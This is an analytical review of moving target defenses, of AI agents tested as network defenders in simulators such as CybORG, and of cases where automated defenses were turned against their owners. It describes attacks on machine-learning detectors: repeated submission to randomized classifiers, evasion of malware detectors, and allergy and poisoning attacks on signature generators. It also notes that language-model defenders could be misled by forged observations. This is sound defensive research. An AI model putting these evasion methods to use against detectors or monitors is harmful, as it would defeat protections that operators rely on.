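Adding random delays doesn't hide such differences for long, because an attacker who averages n measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n. Frequent changes do help, because they limit how many measurements the attacker can take of each configuration. An attacker who recognizes a configuration still has to break in, but can choose an attack that fits it.

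### Timeliness

Timeliness means that the system changes after the attacker has learned something and before they can use it. If the attacker stops observing at time t₀ and the attack takes time T, the condition is

I(D at t₀ + T; D at τ) = 0 for every time τ up to t₀.

In words, nothing the attacker saw before launching the attack is any help by the time the attack takes effect.

ASLR often fails this condition because it sets the layout when a program starts, while many attacks obtain an address from the running program. With simple ASLR, one leaked address can be enough. Software can build the attack automatically, so according to Evans and colleagues, the defender has only about two network round trips to change the layout again. They consider changing it that often too much overhead for most services.

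Shuffling the code thoroughly gives the defender more time, because the attacker then has to search the program's memory for usable fragments. Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, measured how long this search takes in programs such as the Firefox browser and the nginx web server. They concluded that the defender would have to reshuffle the code at least every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the program. Those limits apply to the search method they tested, and a faster one would shorten them. They also found that shuffling individual instructions once could remove up to 90 percent of the usable fragments, so a more thorough change can sometimes replace more frequent ones.

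Hobson and colleagues found weaknesses of all three kinds in each technique they examined: ASLR, instruction-set randomization and software diversity. They consider poor timeliness the greatest flaw in existing designs. Many designers include a timer or trigger without showing that it is related to when an attacker learns something or acts on it.

### What premise 2 needs in order to hold

Premise 2 can be true of a particular attack but is unlikely to be true of a whole system. The attack has to depend on something that moves, and the parts that stay still must neither reveal the moving part nor be enough for an attack by themselves. Many possibilities must remain after the attacker has used past addresses, response times and other clues to rule some out. The change also has to come after the attacker learns the information and before they use it, which is realistic against an attacker who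 needs thousands of probes but very difficult against one who can use a leaked address immediately.

A moving target defense also has to provide enough protection to justify slowing the system down. Hobson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a defense is less likely to be adopted if it slows a system by more than a few percent. Changing a key ten times a second exceeds that, with a slowdown of 14 percent. They also compare moving targets with defenses that rule out an attack completely. One such defense makes C programs safe from memory errors but adds 116 percent to their running time. A defense that only makes the same attacks less likely to succeed has to slow programs down by less than that to be worth choosing. Against pure guessing, a longer key is usually a better choice than more frequent changes.

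A fast AI agent would mainly help with timeliness. It can't supply more addresses than the cloud provider offers, and even its help with timing is limited, because an attacker who only observes the system may give no sign until the attack begins. The system therefore has to change on a schedule the attacker can't learn. A simple timer with random intervals can provide one, although an agent might be better at choosing their length.

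## How moving target defense performs in experiments

Researchers can test timeliness by building a network, attacking it and varying how often it moves. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small emulated company network. The network has an internet-facing web server, an internal application server, a database and an office workstation. Four switches connect them, and a central controller sets the path traffic takes through the switches. In the moving versions, the controller picks new paths at random every 10, 20 or 30 seconds, but the servers keep their addresses and software.

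The attacker starts outside and tries to copy the contents of the database. In one scenario, a flaw lets the attacker run code on the web server, and they then have to find and break into the application server and the database. In another, they trick the web server into forwarding requests to the application server, which saves them one search. In the last, they start with a stolen password. Farhad and colleagues give these success rates:

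| Scenario | Fixed paths | New paths every 30 s | Every 20 s | Every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the web server | 100% | 54% | 36% | 4% |
| Forwarded requests | 100% | 73% | 60% | 20% |
| Stolen password | 100% | 64% | 49% | 16% |

Changing paths every 10 seconds roughly doubled the load on the controller's processor, from 7.56 to 14.90 percent, and raised its memory use from 21 to 37 percent. The web server's response time to outside requests rose from 5.2 to 9.1 milliseconds. None of the ten runs had an interruption, and the network carried up to 31 percent more data per second. Farhad and colleagues conclude that security need not reduce performance. But they attribute the higher data rate partly to more direct forwarding rules, which a network with fixed paths could also use.

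They also combine eight measures of overhead into a single figure of 4.9 percent, which they apply to all three intervals. That figure matches their measurements at 30 seconds. The same calculation with the measurements at 10 seconds, the most secure setting, gives about 23 percent.

### Where the success rates come from

Farhad and colleagues ran the attacks with real network traffic, but the success rates come from a formula, not from a count of successful attacks. Their appendix says so, and every rate in the table matches the formula:

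chance that reconnaissance is still valid = (T − A) / T

T is the time between changes, and A is the time the attacker needs to explore the network and exploit what they find. An attacker who starts at a random moment finishes before the next change only if they start in the first T − A seconds of the interval. If A is longer than T, the chance of finishing in time is zero.

Farhad and colleagues set A at eight seconds. With new paths every 10 seconds, the chance of getting through one step is (10 − 8) / 10, or 20 percent. An attacker who must get through two such steps has a 0.2², or 4 percent, chance. The attacker who forwards requests through the web server faces only one step, so their chance stays at 20 percent.

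These results depend heavily on the assumption that an attacker needs eight seconds for each step. An attacker who needs only four has a 60 percent chance of success at each step and a 36 percent chance overall, nine times as high as with eight seconds. One who needs more than ten never succeeds. Farhad and colleagues allow three seconds for reconnaissance and five for the exploit, although most full scans of a path in their network took between 15 and 21 seconds. An automated attacker might be much faster.

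The formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the schedule. Because the intervals are fixed, an attacker who could tell when a path had changed could start an eight-second attack right afterwards and always finish before the next change 10 seconds later. An attacker might detect the movement, and perhaps its timing, from response times, which varied 32 times as much as before on one path when paths changed every 10 seconds. Farhad and colleagues count this variation as a benefit because it makes the network harder to map.

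The more basic assumption that a new path makes the attacker's knowledge useless is doubtful when the servers keep the same addresses and flaws, and when ordinary users can keep working through every change. The reported delays are less dramatic than the success rates. Full scans slowed from about 16 seconds to about 20, and copying the data took 7 to 15 seconds instead of 2.5. The copying times in the forwarded-requests scenario are 93 percent of those in the code-running scenario at all three intervals. Separate measurements would rarely differ by the same ratio every time, so Farhad and colleagues may have scaled one set of results to get the other.

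All the changes follow a clock, so the results don't apply to defenders that react to alerts.

### Attackers who learn the pattern

Over a longer period, an attacker can learn what a moving system tends to do. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) simulates a defender that keeps switching a machine between operating systems. In each round, the attacker sees which system is running and puts one unit of effort into building an exploit for any system they choose. An exploit takes about 25 rounds to build. It always works on its target, and the probability that it works on another system depends on how much code the two share. The attacker scores only after three successful rounds in a row, to represent an attack that needs some time inside the machine.

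Winterrose and colleagues compared a random schedule with a fixed one. The random schedule picks from five operating systems and never uses the same one twice in a row. The fixed schedule cycles through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD so that the code changes as much as possible from round to round. FreeBSD has very little in common with the other four systems, which are all versions of Linux.

The attackers began as 30 random strategies. After each of 100 generations, the simulation kept some of the most successful strategies and recombined others. Against the fixed schedule, the attackers learned to invest heavily in FreeBSD, because it appears every third round and usually ends a run of successes. Against the random schedule, they learned to neglect it, since about 45 percent of three-round stretches don't include FreeBSD.

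The fixed schedule gave better protection in games of 75 rounds, because an attacker needs about that long to build all three exploits. Once the attacker has all three, the fixed schedule offers no protection, and the random schedule did better in games of 125 rounds. The simulated defender never discovers an exploit or patches a flaw, which probably makes long games look worse for defenders than they would be in practice.

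A defender can also become predictable by always making the choice that looks best. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) studies this problem in simulated power grids. An attacker who knows a grid's electrical properties can falsify its sensor readings so that they still look consistent. The defense changes the properties of some transmission lines so that readings falsified for the old settings no longer fit. Most existing methods calculate a single best adjustment for each operating condition, so similar conditions lead to similar settings.

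Xiao and Weng simulated an attacker who trains a neural network on past readings from a standard test grid. The more readings the attacker had, the fewer attacks the operator detected. Detection fell fastest when the defender always used the single best adjustment from an existing method. Once the attacker had enough readings, detection was highest when the defender chose at random among up to five good but varied adjustments from Xiao and Weng's own method. They have not yet tested an attacker who can recognize a reused setting. An AI agent trained to always take the highest-scoring action could have the same weakness as the defender who always used the single best adjustment.

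### When randomness helps the attacker

Random changes can also make an attack easier. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly until it gets through. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

Suppose a classifier makes a new random choice each time it sees an input, and has a 95 percent chance of catching a particular harmful input on each try. If an attacker submits that input 50 times, the chance that the classifier catches it every time is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If the defender instead makes the random choice once and keeps it, repeating the input doesn't help the attacker, because the classifier either always catches it or never does. There is a 95 percent chance that it always does.

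Lucas and colleagues tested this on a defense for image classifiers that adds random noise to 100 copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who kept trying, the defense held up better when it used the same noise every time than when it used fresh random noise. But randomness did help a different image defense classify pictures that an attacker had tailored to it. That defense got 67 percent of them right with fixed noise and 88 percent with random noise. Alternating between just two noise patterns was enough to reach 83 percent.

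The same arithmetic applies to a machine that switches among five operating systems. If the machine picks one at random and keeps it, an attacker with an exploit for only one system has a 20 percent chance of success. If it picks again before every attempt, the attacker's chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. In the network that Farhad and colleagues built, where each attempt has a 4 percent chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of getting in at least once in 17 independent attempts, which take less than 20 minutes at about a minute each.

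This is consistent with the finding that changing a key can double the work of an attacker who has to guess it. That attacker tries a different key each time and will eventually find a fixed one, while the attacker in the Nag Factor keeps repeating one input. Movement helps less when an attacker needs only one brief success than when they have to stay inside for a while, as in the simulation by Winterrose and colleagues, where the next change may throw them out. Lucas and colleagues also assume that attempts take little effort and carry little risk, which may not hold if the defender notices repeated failures.

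### Defenses that hardly move

Some designs fail because they don't move much in practice. Rashid and Such tested four malware detectors in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. Each detector contains several machine-learning models and is supposed to keep changing how it reaches a verdict. They altered malicious samples from two Android datasets and one Windows dataset to make the detectors classify them as harmless. In some tests, more than 90 percent of the altered samples evaded detection, and some of the moving detectors did no better than a single fixed model.

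Two of the four detectors behaved almost as if they were fixed. MTDeep calculates the best mix of models to use, and for this task it always settled on one model. DeepMTD replaces its models only when it is idle. A third detector, Morphence, replaces its models after a certain number of requests. Rashid and Such could estimate that number by watching when its answers changed, which would allow an attacker to finish an attack before the next replacement.

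Only StratDef, which Rashid and Such designed themselves, regularly gave different answers to the same input. When they built altered samples through repeated requests, a sample that had fooled StratDef fooled it again about half the time on two of the collections and every time on the third. Samples that had fooled the other three detectors always fooled them again. The tests altered lists of program features, such as the system functions a program calls, rather than working programs, so real evasion may be harder.

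Rashid and Such advise developers to check that a defense actually changes in use and to avoid making the changes depend only on what users do. In Morphence, every request, including the attacker's, brings the next change closer, so the attacker has some control over the timing.

### What the controller exposes

Many moving target defenses for networks depend on software-defined networking, in which a central controller programs all the switches. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, call it a key enabler of these defenses. Chakkour, Biswas and Gudla (2026), in *Resource versus Responsiveness*, cite a review that found more than 80 such systems.

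In a network with moving addresses, the controller keeps a list that links each temporary address to a real machine, so an intruder who can read the list doesn't have to search for the machines. An intruder who took over the controller would also control all of the network's traffic. *A Survey of Software-Defined Smart Grid Networks* (2023) therefore urges operators to secure their controllers and describes defenses that change the controller's own address.

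The controller is new attack surface if the organization installs it in order to move addresses, because messages that would have had no effect on the old network can now disrupt the new one. If the network already had a controller, moving addresses mostly adds to its load.

Outsiders may be able to affect the controller without breaking into it. When a switch receives a packet that matches none of its rules, it asks the controller what to do, so anyone who can send such packets creates work for the controller. Chakkour and colleagues estimate that the controller's work per second grows in proportion to

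(N + G)/T + λ(C + H)

N is the number of protected machines, G the number of old addresses still in use, and T the time between address changes. λ is the number of new connections per second, C the work of calculating a path, and H the number of switches along it. Changing addresses every 10 seconds instead of every 60 makes the first part six times as large if G stays the same. A flood of new connections increases the second part.

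Chakkour and colleagues ran the same address-changing program on three widely used controllers, in a test network of 500 machines that received new addresses every minute. The round trip for a new connection took less than 0.2 milliseconds on two of the controllers, but about 16 milliseconds on the third, Ryu, or roughly 100 times as long. Ryu handles one task at a time, so new connections had to wait while it updated the addresses, and a small share of them failed. The researchers call the underlying problem a rotation race, in which an address changes before a connection to it is complete. All three controllers kept existing connections open. Ryu also used about a tenth as much memory as the others, which may lead operators to choose it without measuring the delays.

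The test had no attacker, so these delays came from ordinary use. An attacker who opened many connections during an address change might make the delays worse.

Li (2026) proposes in *LLM* (the name refers to a kind of neural network, not to large language models) that machines move mainly when there are signs of an attack, which would reduce the controller's work. The design treats a connection attempt to an unused address as a probable scan, predicts which addresses the attacker will try next, and moves machines away from them. If there are no scans, the machines still move after a set time. Li reports that in a network of eight machines, the design gave better protection and had lower overhead than a baseline strategy.

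Scans can also help a defender because attackers who have to search harder reveal more about themselves, as Cho and colleagues point out. But in Li's design, a scan of empty addresses also affects where machines move. An attacker might scan to trigger a series of changes or to steer machines toward particular addresses. If this overloaded the controller or broke users' connections, it would meet the test for new attack surface. Li's simulated attackers scan only to find machines, so the experiment can't be used to judge how serious the problem is.

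### Why few organizations use it

Some older designs interrupted service much more noticeably. Farhad and colleagues cite one that regularly replaced virtual machines and lost service for about 11 seconds each time. Li describes a scheme that could change addresses at most once every 15 minutes and could break active connections when it did.

In *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection* (2016), Hamlet and Lamb of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, suspect that side effects like these explain the low adoption of moving target defense. They observe that more than ten years of work had produced only a few widely used defenses. Attackers depend on parts of a system staying the same, but so do its users and administrators. For example, an unexpected change to a machine's address disrupts its open connections, whether an attacker or a legitimate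 user is using them.

Hamlet and Lamb propose mapping what each group depends on and giving every step a cost. The defender then looks for changes that make the attacker's cheapest route more expensive without doing the same to everyone else. They don't simply add up the costs of the steps, because a route would then look harder just because someone had described it in more detail. Taking only the hardest step would be wrong too, since two hard steps are worse than one. Instead, they convert each cost d into (m − d)/m, where m is the highest possible cost, and treat the result roughly like a probability of success. They multiply these values and convert the product back into a cost:

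total cost = m × (1 − product of all the (m − d)/m)

If the highest possible cost is 10, two steps that cost 5 each have a total cost of 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.5. The costs are estimates, with the attacker's steps rated low, medium or high, so the method is better for comparing routes than for measuring how hard any one route is.

Memory-layout randomization, Hamlet and Lamb's example of a success, fits this explanation. Many attacks require knowing where a program keeps its code, which the program's users never need to know. Hamlet and Lamb add that randomization works best with a second protection that prevents programs from running code stored in areas meant for data. They consider neither particularly effective alone.

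Addresses are harder to change without disturbing users. In the design that Chakkour and colleagues tested, an open connection keeps its old address until it ends, so the change interrupts neither users nor an intruder who is already connected. To cut off only the intruder, the defender must identify the hostile connections, and changing addresses on a schedule doesn't reveal which ones they are.

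## How well AI agents defend networks in tests

To cut off an intruder without disturbing anyone else, a defender must judge which machines and connections are hostile. Premise 3 is that AI agents can make these judgments and act on them quickly without breaking the service. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulated networks. Two contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the related skill of repairing software.

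### Machines that patch themselves

In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven machines defended themselves without human help. Each ran its own copies of the same programs and had to find flaws in them, patch its copies and show that it could attack its rivals' copies.

A machine could lose points by patching a flaw that nobody was attacking. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, during which it scored nothing. The machine also lost points if the patch broke some functions or slowed the program down. The organizers gave every patched program to the rival teams, who could study it to find out what had changed.

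In the later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams no longer attacked each other. Seven teams built systems that combined language models with older analysis tools to search open-source software for flaws the organizers had planted. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Writing a patch can now be fast, although people still have to check and install it. The contest tested patches on copies of the software, not on services with users, so it is weak evidence about whether patching disrupts those services.

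### How the CAGE challenges train and score a defender

The best-known tests of AI agents that respond to intrusions are the CAGE challenges, competitions run by the Technical Cooperation Program, a defense research partnership. All use a simulator called CybORG. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two involved a small company network and the third a network of drones, with attackers written for each scenario.

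The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, has five agents defending different parts of a larger network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Simulated employees use the network throughout, and occasionally one falls for a phishing message and gives the attacker access to a machine. Each agent sees suspicious events in its own part of the network, but not which machines the attacker controls. Ordinary work also sets off false alarms. The agents can send each other one byte per step.

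An episode lasts 500 steps. Analyzing a machine or placing a decoy takes an agent two steps, removing malicious processes takes three, and restoring a machine from a clean copy takes five. The agent can also block traffic between zones. Restoring a machine puts it out of use for a while, and blocking a zone can cut off employees as well as the attacker.

The score consists of penalties. The team loses points when the attacker disrupts a service, and when employees can't do their work or reach a service, whether the attacker or a defender caused the problem. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) point out in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that the team also loses a point for each restore, a penalty missing from the challenge's own scoring tables. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593.

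A learned defender needs many training episodes. KEEP, one of the leading CAGE 4 defenders, stops improving after around 50,000 episodes, or 25 million steps, according to a comment in its training code. Nobody could do that much trial and error on a working network, so this research depends on simulators.

### What learned defenders get right and wrong

KEEP scored −194 in CAGE 4. H-MARL Expert, which its developers released after the competition, scored −130. Both lost at most 3 percent as many points as a passive team loses.

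KEEP's individual decisions are less impressive. Rice and colleagues recorded 100 episodes and compared KEEP's restores with the true state of each machine. KEEP made about 77 restores per episode, and the attacker controlled the machine just before the restore finished in only 45.6 percent of them. By that measure, about 42 restores per episode were unnecessary. Picking machines at random would have been right about 19 percent of the time, so KEEP learned something about where the attacker was.

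The one-point penalty for each restore made up 41 percent of KEEP's total loss. H-MARL Expert restored machines about half as often, which accounts for 40 points of the 51-point difference between the two defenders in these tests.

Training the same design again can also produce a noticeably worse defender. Rice and colleagues fixed some errors in KEEP's published training program, then trained KEEP from scratch three times. The three defenders scored −317, −219 and −190.

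### Language models against learned policies

A general-purpose language model can defend a network without training in the simulator and can give reasons for its actions. Castro and colleagues compared a team of agents run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a team of KEEP agents. The KEEP team averaged −493 across several scripted attackers, and the language-model team averaged −2,547. Against an attacker that focused on disrupting services, the language-model team did worse than having no defenders. Each test consisted of only two episodes.

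The instructions probably explain part of the gap. Castro and colleagues didn't tell the models how the simulation was scored, and warned them that restoring machines and blocking traffic would disrupt users. In one episode, a stronger model, o3-mini, controlled one of the five agents. It relied on decoys and analysis and avoided restoring machines. The instructions also left out the option of waiting. In about a fifth of its decisions in that episode, o3-mini noted that a decoy was still being set up and ordered an analysis anyway. Rice and colleagues point out that CybORG ignores orders to a busy agent.

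Later results are much better for language models. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, divide the job between a planner and an executor. The planner picks one part of the network to protect for the next five steps. At each step, the executor isolates a machine, places a decoy or does nothing. They tested this design in Cyberwheel, another simulator, on networks of three sizes. They trained the learned planner and executor separately for each size, while the language models had no training for the task. This is how often the attacker managed to disrupt its target, as a percentage of steps:

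| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both learned | 1.22% | 5.10% | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B as planner, learned executor | 16.45% | 3.20% | 9.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B in both roles | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.00% |

A better planner helped little unless the executor was also better. On the largest network, three language models used as planners produced identical results, which suggests that their choices hardly affected what the learned executor did. Not every model did well in both roles. A 70-billion-parameter model specialized in cybersecurity kept disruption to 0.05 percent on the smallest network but allowed 11.6 percent on the largest. Doppalapudi and colleagues ran 20 episodes of 100 steps for each setup, using a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

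### How fast the agents decide

In the tests by Castro and colleagues, runs with language models took 78 minutes on average, compared with 45 seconds for the learned team. The scores don't reflect this difference because the simulation gives the attacker only one turn per step, however long the defender takes to choose. On a real network, the attacker would keep acting while the defender decided.

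Combining the two kinds of agent can make decisions much faster. *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to read a written summary of the network and send learned agents where they are needed. The four kinds of learned agent patch machines, isolate them, clean infected ones or bring isolated ones back. The simulated cloud network had up to 450 machines and was modeled on a real dataset. A decision took about 0.34 seconds with 30 machines and 0.37 seconds with 450. Purely learned defenders took between 0.07 and 0.14 seconds.

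Planning a whole recovery takes much longer. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes an agent that reads logs and alerts and works toward six goals: containing the attack, finding out how far it has spread, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, strengthening the system and restoring service. At each step, a 14-billion-parameter language model proposes three actions and simulates three possible recoveries for each. The agent takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. If the next alerts differ from its predictions, a larger model, GPT-5.2, suggests another explanation of the attack, and the agent plans again.

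Gao and colleagues report that their agent's recoveries were up to 23 percent faster than those planned by DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. But they measured time by counting each action as one unit, or two if GPT-5.2 judged it superfluous, and a failed recovery as 20. GPT-5.2 also helped the agent plan, which makes it a questionable judge. The test used logs of past incidents, so the planned actions never affected a running network.

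The agent took 20 minutes on average to produce a five-action plan. That is quick when recovery might otherwise take days, but an intruder can move between machines in minutes. The agent also predicted alerts much less accurately during normal activity than during an attack. Gao and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, which have no pattern to learn.

### How much they disrupt the network

A defender can stop almost any attack by isolating enough machines. Doppalapudi and colleagues deduct 10 points for isolating a healthy machine, but they don't report total scores or how often defenders isolated healthy machines. A defender that isolated every machine would score very well on the measures they do report. With one action per step, it could isolate the whole 15-machine network in 15 steps. In the largest network, it could isolate at most 100 of the 1,010 machines per episode, so mass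 isolation is a less likely explanation for the good results there. Isolating a few important servers might still be enough to produce those results.

Peng and colleagues measure disruption by counting a machine as healthy only if it is neither compromised nor isolated. In a 30-machine network whose layout kept changing, their system kept 91 percent of machines healthy on average, compared with 59 to 84 percent for five purely learned defenders. The learned defenders tended to isolate too many machines when the attacker went after the most vulnerable ones.

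An operator could also adjust the system's priorities in ordinary language. After an operator told the system to put the central servers first, the share of those servers that were healthy rose from 85 to 91 percent, but the defense held out for about three fewer steps on average, in episodes of up to 100 steps.

The language model's reasoning contradicted the facts it had been given, or broke the required format, in 8.9 percent of decisions. Further reasoning steps corrected most of these errors, but 0.71 percent of final decisions still contained one. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.9929¹⁰⁰, or about 51 percent. These figures may include harmless errors, such as badly formatted commands, and they exclude decisions that were consistent with the facts but unwise.

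### From simulation to running machines

An agent may learn to exploit quirks of its simulator. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that such an agent can do very well in training and then behave badly and unpredictably on a real network.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained agents in simulation and tested them on 37 virtual machines running Windows and Linux. The machines produced real logs, and programs imitated office workers. The earlier trials of this kind that they found had fewer than ten machines each. An automated attack tool called Lore had two hours to break in, about as long as it needs on an undefended network. The defending agent could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

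One of the learned agents consistently had lower total costs than a hand-written program that acted on every alert. The hand-written program stopped Lore but caused a lot of disruption. Five people with experience in log analysis had the lowest costs of all, and they handled false alarms better than every automated defender. Five people is a small group, but this test is the closest of these to a working network, and its results count against the part of premise 3 about not breaking the service. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the approach has potential but needs much more work to be practical.

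### Attackers that don't adapt

Many defenders face the same attackers in the test as in training. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first CAGE challenge trained a separate policy against each of the two active attackers and a third policy to choose between them. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winning defender lost no more than 8.09 points on average in 100 steps. It would have lost 10 points per step for a single compromised operational server. This is a nearly perfect defense against the two attackers it trained on, but it is little evidence of how the defender would handle an unfamiliar one.

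The other trials vary in how familiar the attacker was:

| Trial | Network | Attacker in the test | Had the defender trained against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues | Simulated | Several scripts | Learned team: similar scripts. Language models: no training |
| Doppalapudi and colleagues | Simulated | One script | Learned version: yes. Language models: no training |
| Peng and colleagues | Simulated | Three scripts, used in turn | Some scripts were new to it |
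| Gao and colleagues | Recorded logs | Past attacks | No, it trained on a separate dataset |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Virtual machines | Lore | No, it trained in a simulator |

None of these trials trained the attacker against the defender. Lore is a general-purpose tool, and a recorded attack can't respond to what the defender does. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) did train attackers against four CAGE 4 defenders. The defenders' results were 628 percent worse on average than their results against the standard attacker.

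Even a different attacker script can greatly change the defenders' scores. Rice and colleagues wrote one that concentrates on disrupting services, and both KEEP and H-MARL Expert lost about six times as many points against it as against the standard script. Part of that increase occurs because this attacker does more damage with each machine it controls, not because the defenders make worse decisions.

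Learned policies and the small language models that direct them can act as fast as premise 3 requires. The evidence that agents choose the right actions is good only for attackers that don't adapt to them, and the evidence that agents avoid disrupting legitimate users is even weaker. CAGE 4 scores penalize lost availability, so they measure little about how well agents prevent theft. Castro and colleagues point out that real attackers often compromise systems without interrupting any service. The attackers in these trials also didn't try to turn the defender against its own network. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could mislead their language model with false observations, but they did not study this.

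## How older automated defenses were turned against their owners

People had found ways to make automated defenses harm their owners long before anyone gave a language model control of a network. The technology differs widely between cases, but each has the same three parts: a rule that is right when its input is genuine, an input an attacker can forge, and an action that does damage when it hits the wrong target. A fix can address any of the three.

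### Locking people out of their accounts

Account lockout is the simplest case. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is a sensible defense against guessing, but it lets anyone who knows the username lock out the owner.

Suppose a company locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords. An attacker can keep one employee out all day by entering ten wrong passwords an hour. Keeping out 1,000 employees takes 10,000 an hour, or about three a second, which is easy for one computer. The same rule limits an attacker who is trying to guess a password to 240 guesses per account per day.

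If the company shortens the lock to five minutes, a vandal has to send six times as many wrong passwords to keep the owner out, but a guesser also gets six times as many guesses. This is usually a good trade-off, because 1,440 guesses a day are still far too few to find a decent password. Instead of locking the account, a service can also slow down the computer that sends the wrong passwords, or let the owner in from a device they have used before. Both remedies rely on something harder to fake than a failed login, although an attacker with many computers can get around the slowdown.

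### Blocking forged addresses

A firewall that blocks the apparent sender of an attack can cut off a customer whose address the attacker has forged. *Your Censor is My Censor*, a 2021 study by Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues, tested this kind of abuse on the equipment that China, Iran and Kazakhstan use to censor the internet. After detecting a forbidden request, some of these systems keep blocking harmless traffic between the same two machines for a while. Every system in the study reacted without confirming that both machines were taking part, so an outsider could forge a forbidden request in someone else's name and get that person blocked.

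Bock and colleagues attacked only their own machines, in 17 places around the world. Every attempt succeeded in Iran. In Kazakhstan, every attempt succeeded with one type of web traffic, but results with another depended on the victim's location. In China, the success rate ranged from zero to 100 percent, depending on the locations and the type of traffic.

The blocks were short, usually one to three minutes, but the attacker could keep renewing them. Doing so in Iran took about 422 kilobits per second, a small fraction of an ordinary home connection. The systems in Iran and Kazakhstan also restarted the timer whenever the victim sent more matching traffic, so a victim who kept trying to reconnect prolonged the block. But each attack affected only one service on one server, and Bock and colleagues thought it infeasible to cut off all contact between two machines in Iran or Kazakhstan.

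The attack would fail if the equipment tracked complete connections. The researchers doubt that censors could easily do this at national scale, because the two directions of a connection may pass through different equipment. They recommend stricter checks on which packets to drop and an end to blocking that continues after the forbidden request.

In 2014 the developers of VPN Gate, a service for getting around censorship, noticed that China's censors were copying its published list of servers and blocking every address on it. According to Bock and colleagues, the developers added unrelated addresses to the list, and for two days they could control what China blocked, until the censors began checking addresses before blocking them.

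The victims in these cases were people whose traffic crossed the censor's network, not the censor itself. The same attack on a company with similar equipment at the edge of its network would cut off the company's own customers. In a companion study, Bock, Alaraj and colleagues found that attackers could also use ordinary firewalls and intrusion prevention systems to flood other people's machines with traffic.

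### Teaching a defender to block ordinary traffic

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) could spread faster than people could respond. Researchers therefore built systems that automatically generated blocking rules, called signatures. These systems typically collected suspicious traffic, searched it for byte patterns that many samples shared, and blocked later traffic containing those patterns.

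*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006, in Zamboni and Kruegel's *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection*) showed how an attacker could make an automatic signature generator block its owner's normal traffic. Chung and Mok called this an allergy attack, after the immune system's reaction to harmless substances. In their experiments, they gave one such system, Autograph, recorded traffic from two machines they controlled and tried to make it block requests for three university web pages.

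Chung and Mok added the requests for all three pages to Autograph's list of patterns that it must never block. The attack still worked, because the list covered particular fragments of a request and Autograph could build a signature from a piece that straddled two of them. At every setting where the samples were long enough to produce a signature, at least eight of ten rounds produced one that would block the page. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, one of the main browsers of the time. The test ran offline, without the other suspicious traffic that a working system would collect, though Chung and Mok expected an attacker could overcome that traffic with more machines.

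Defenders can compare each new signature with a sample of normal traffic before using it, but an attacker can get around this check by targeting traffic that doesn't exist yet, such as requests for a page whose address will contain next week's date. The signature matches nothing in the sample, so it passes the check and later blocks legitimate requests. Chung and Mok (2007) argued in a follow-up paper that this safeguard can't stop allergy attacks as long as normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

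Chung and Mok also analyzed eight other systems on paper. They traced the weakness to signatures that ignored what each part of the traffic did. A system could mistake part of an ordinary web request for the mark of a worm because it had arrived with the worm. One design, Vigilante, appeared to avoid this weakness. It waited until an input had started to take control of a program, replayed the attack in isolation, and worked out which properties of the input had made the attack succeed. Its filter then blocked only inputs with those properties. Ordinary requests don't take control of programs, so an attacker couldn't get Vigilante to block them.

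### Misleading a learner with genuine attacks

Confirming that each sample is a real attack doesn't always protect a learning system, because the attacker writes the worm and can add features that have nothing to do with how it works. In *Paragraph*, presented at the same 2006 conference, Newsome, Karp and Song misled Polygraph even when it labeled every sample correctly. They had designed Polygraph to recognize worms that change their appearance with each copy.

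In one version, Polygraph learned a signature that depended on the added features, and later copies of the worm left them out. Newsome and colleagues modeled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines. It infected about 0.5 percent of them before Polygraph had a correct signature, but up to 33 percent when it used the deception. This is a serious weakness but not new attack surface, because the worm would also have infected those machines if Polygraph had not been there.

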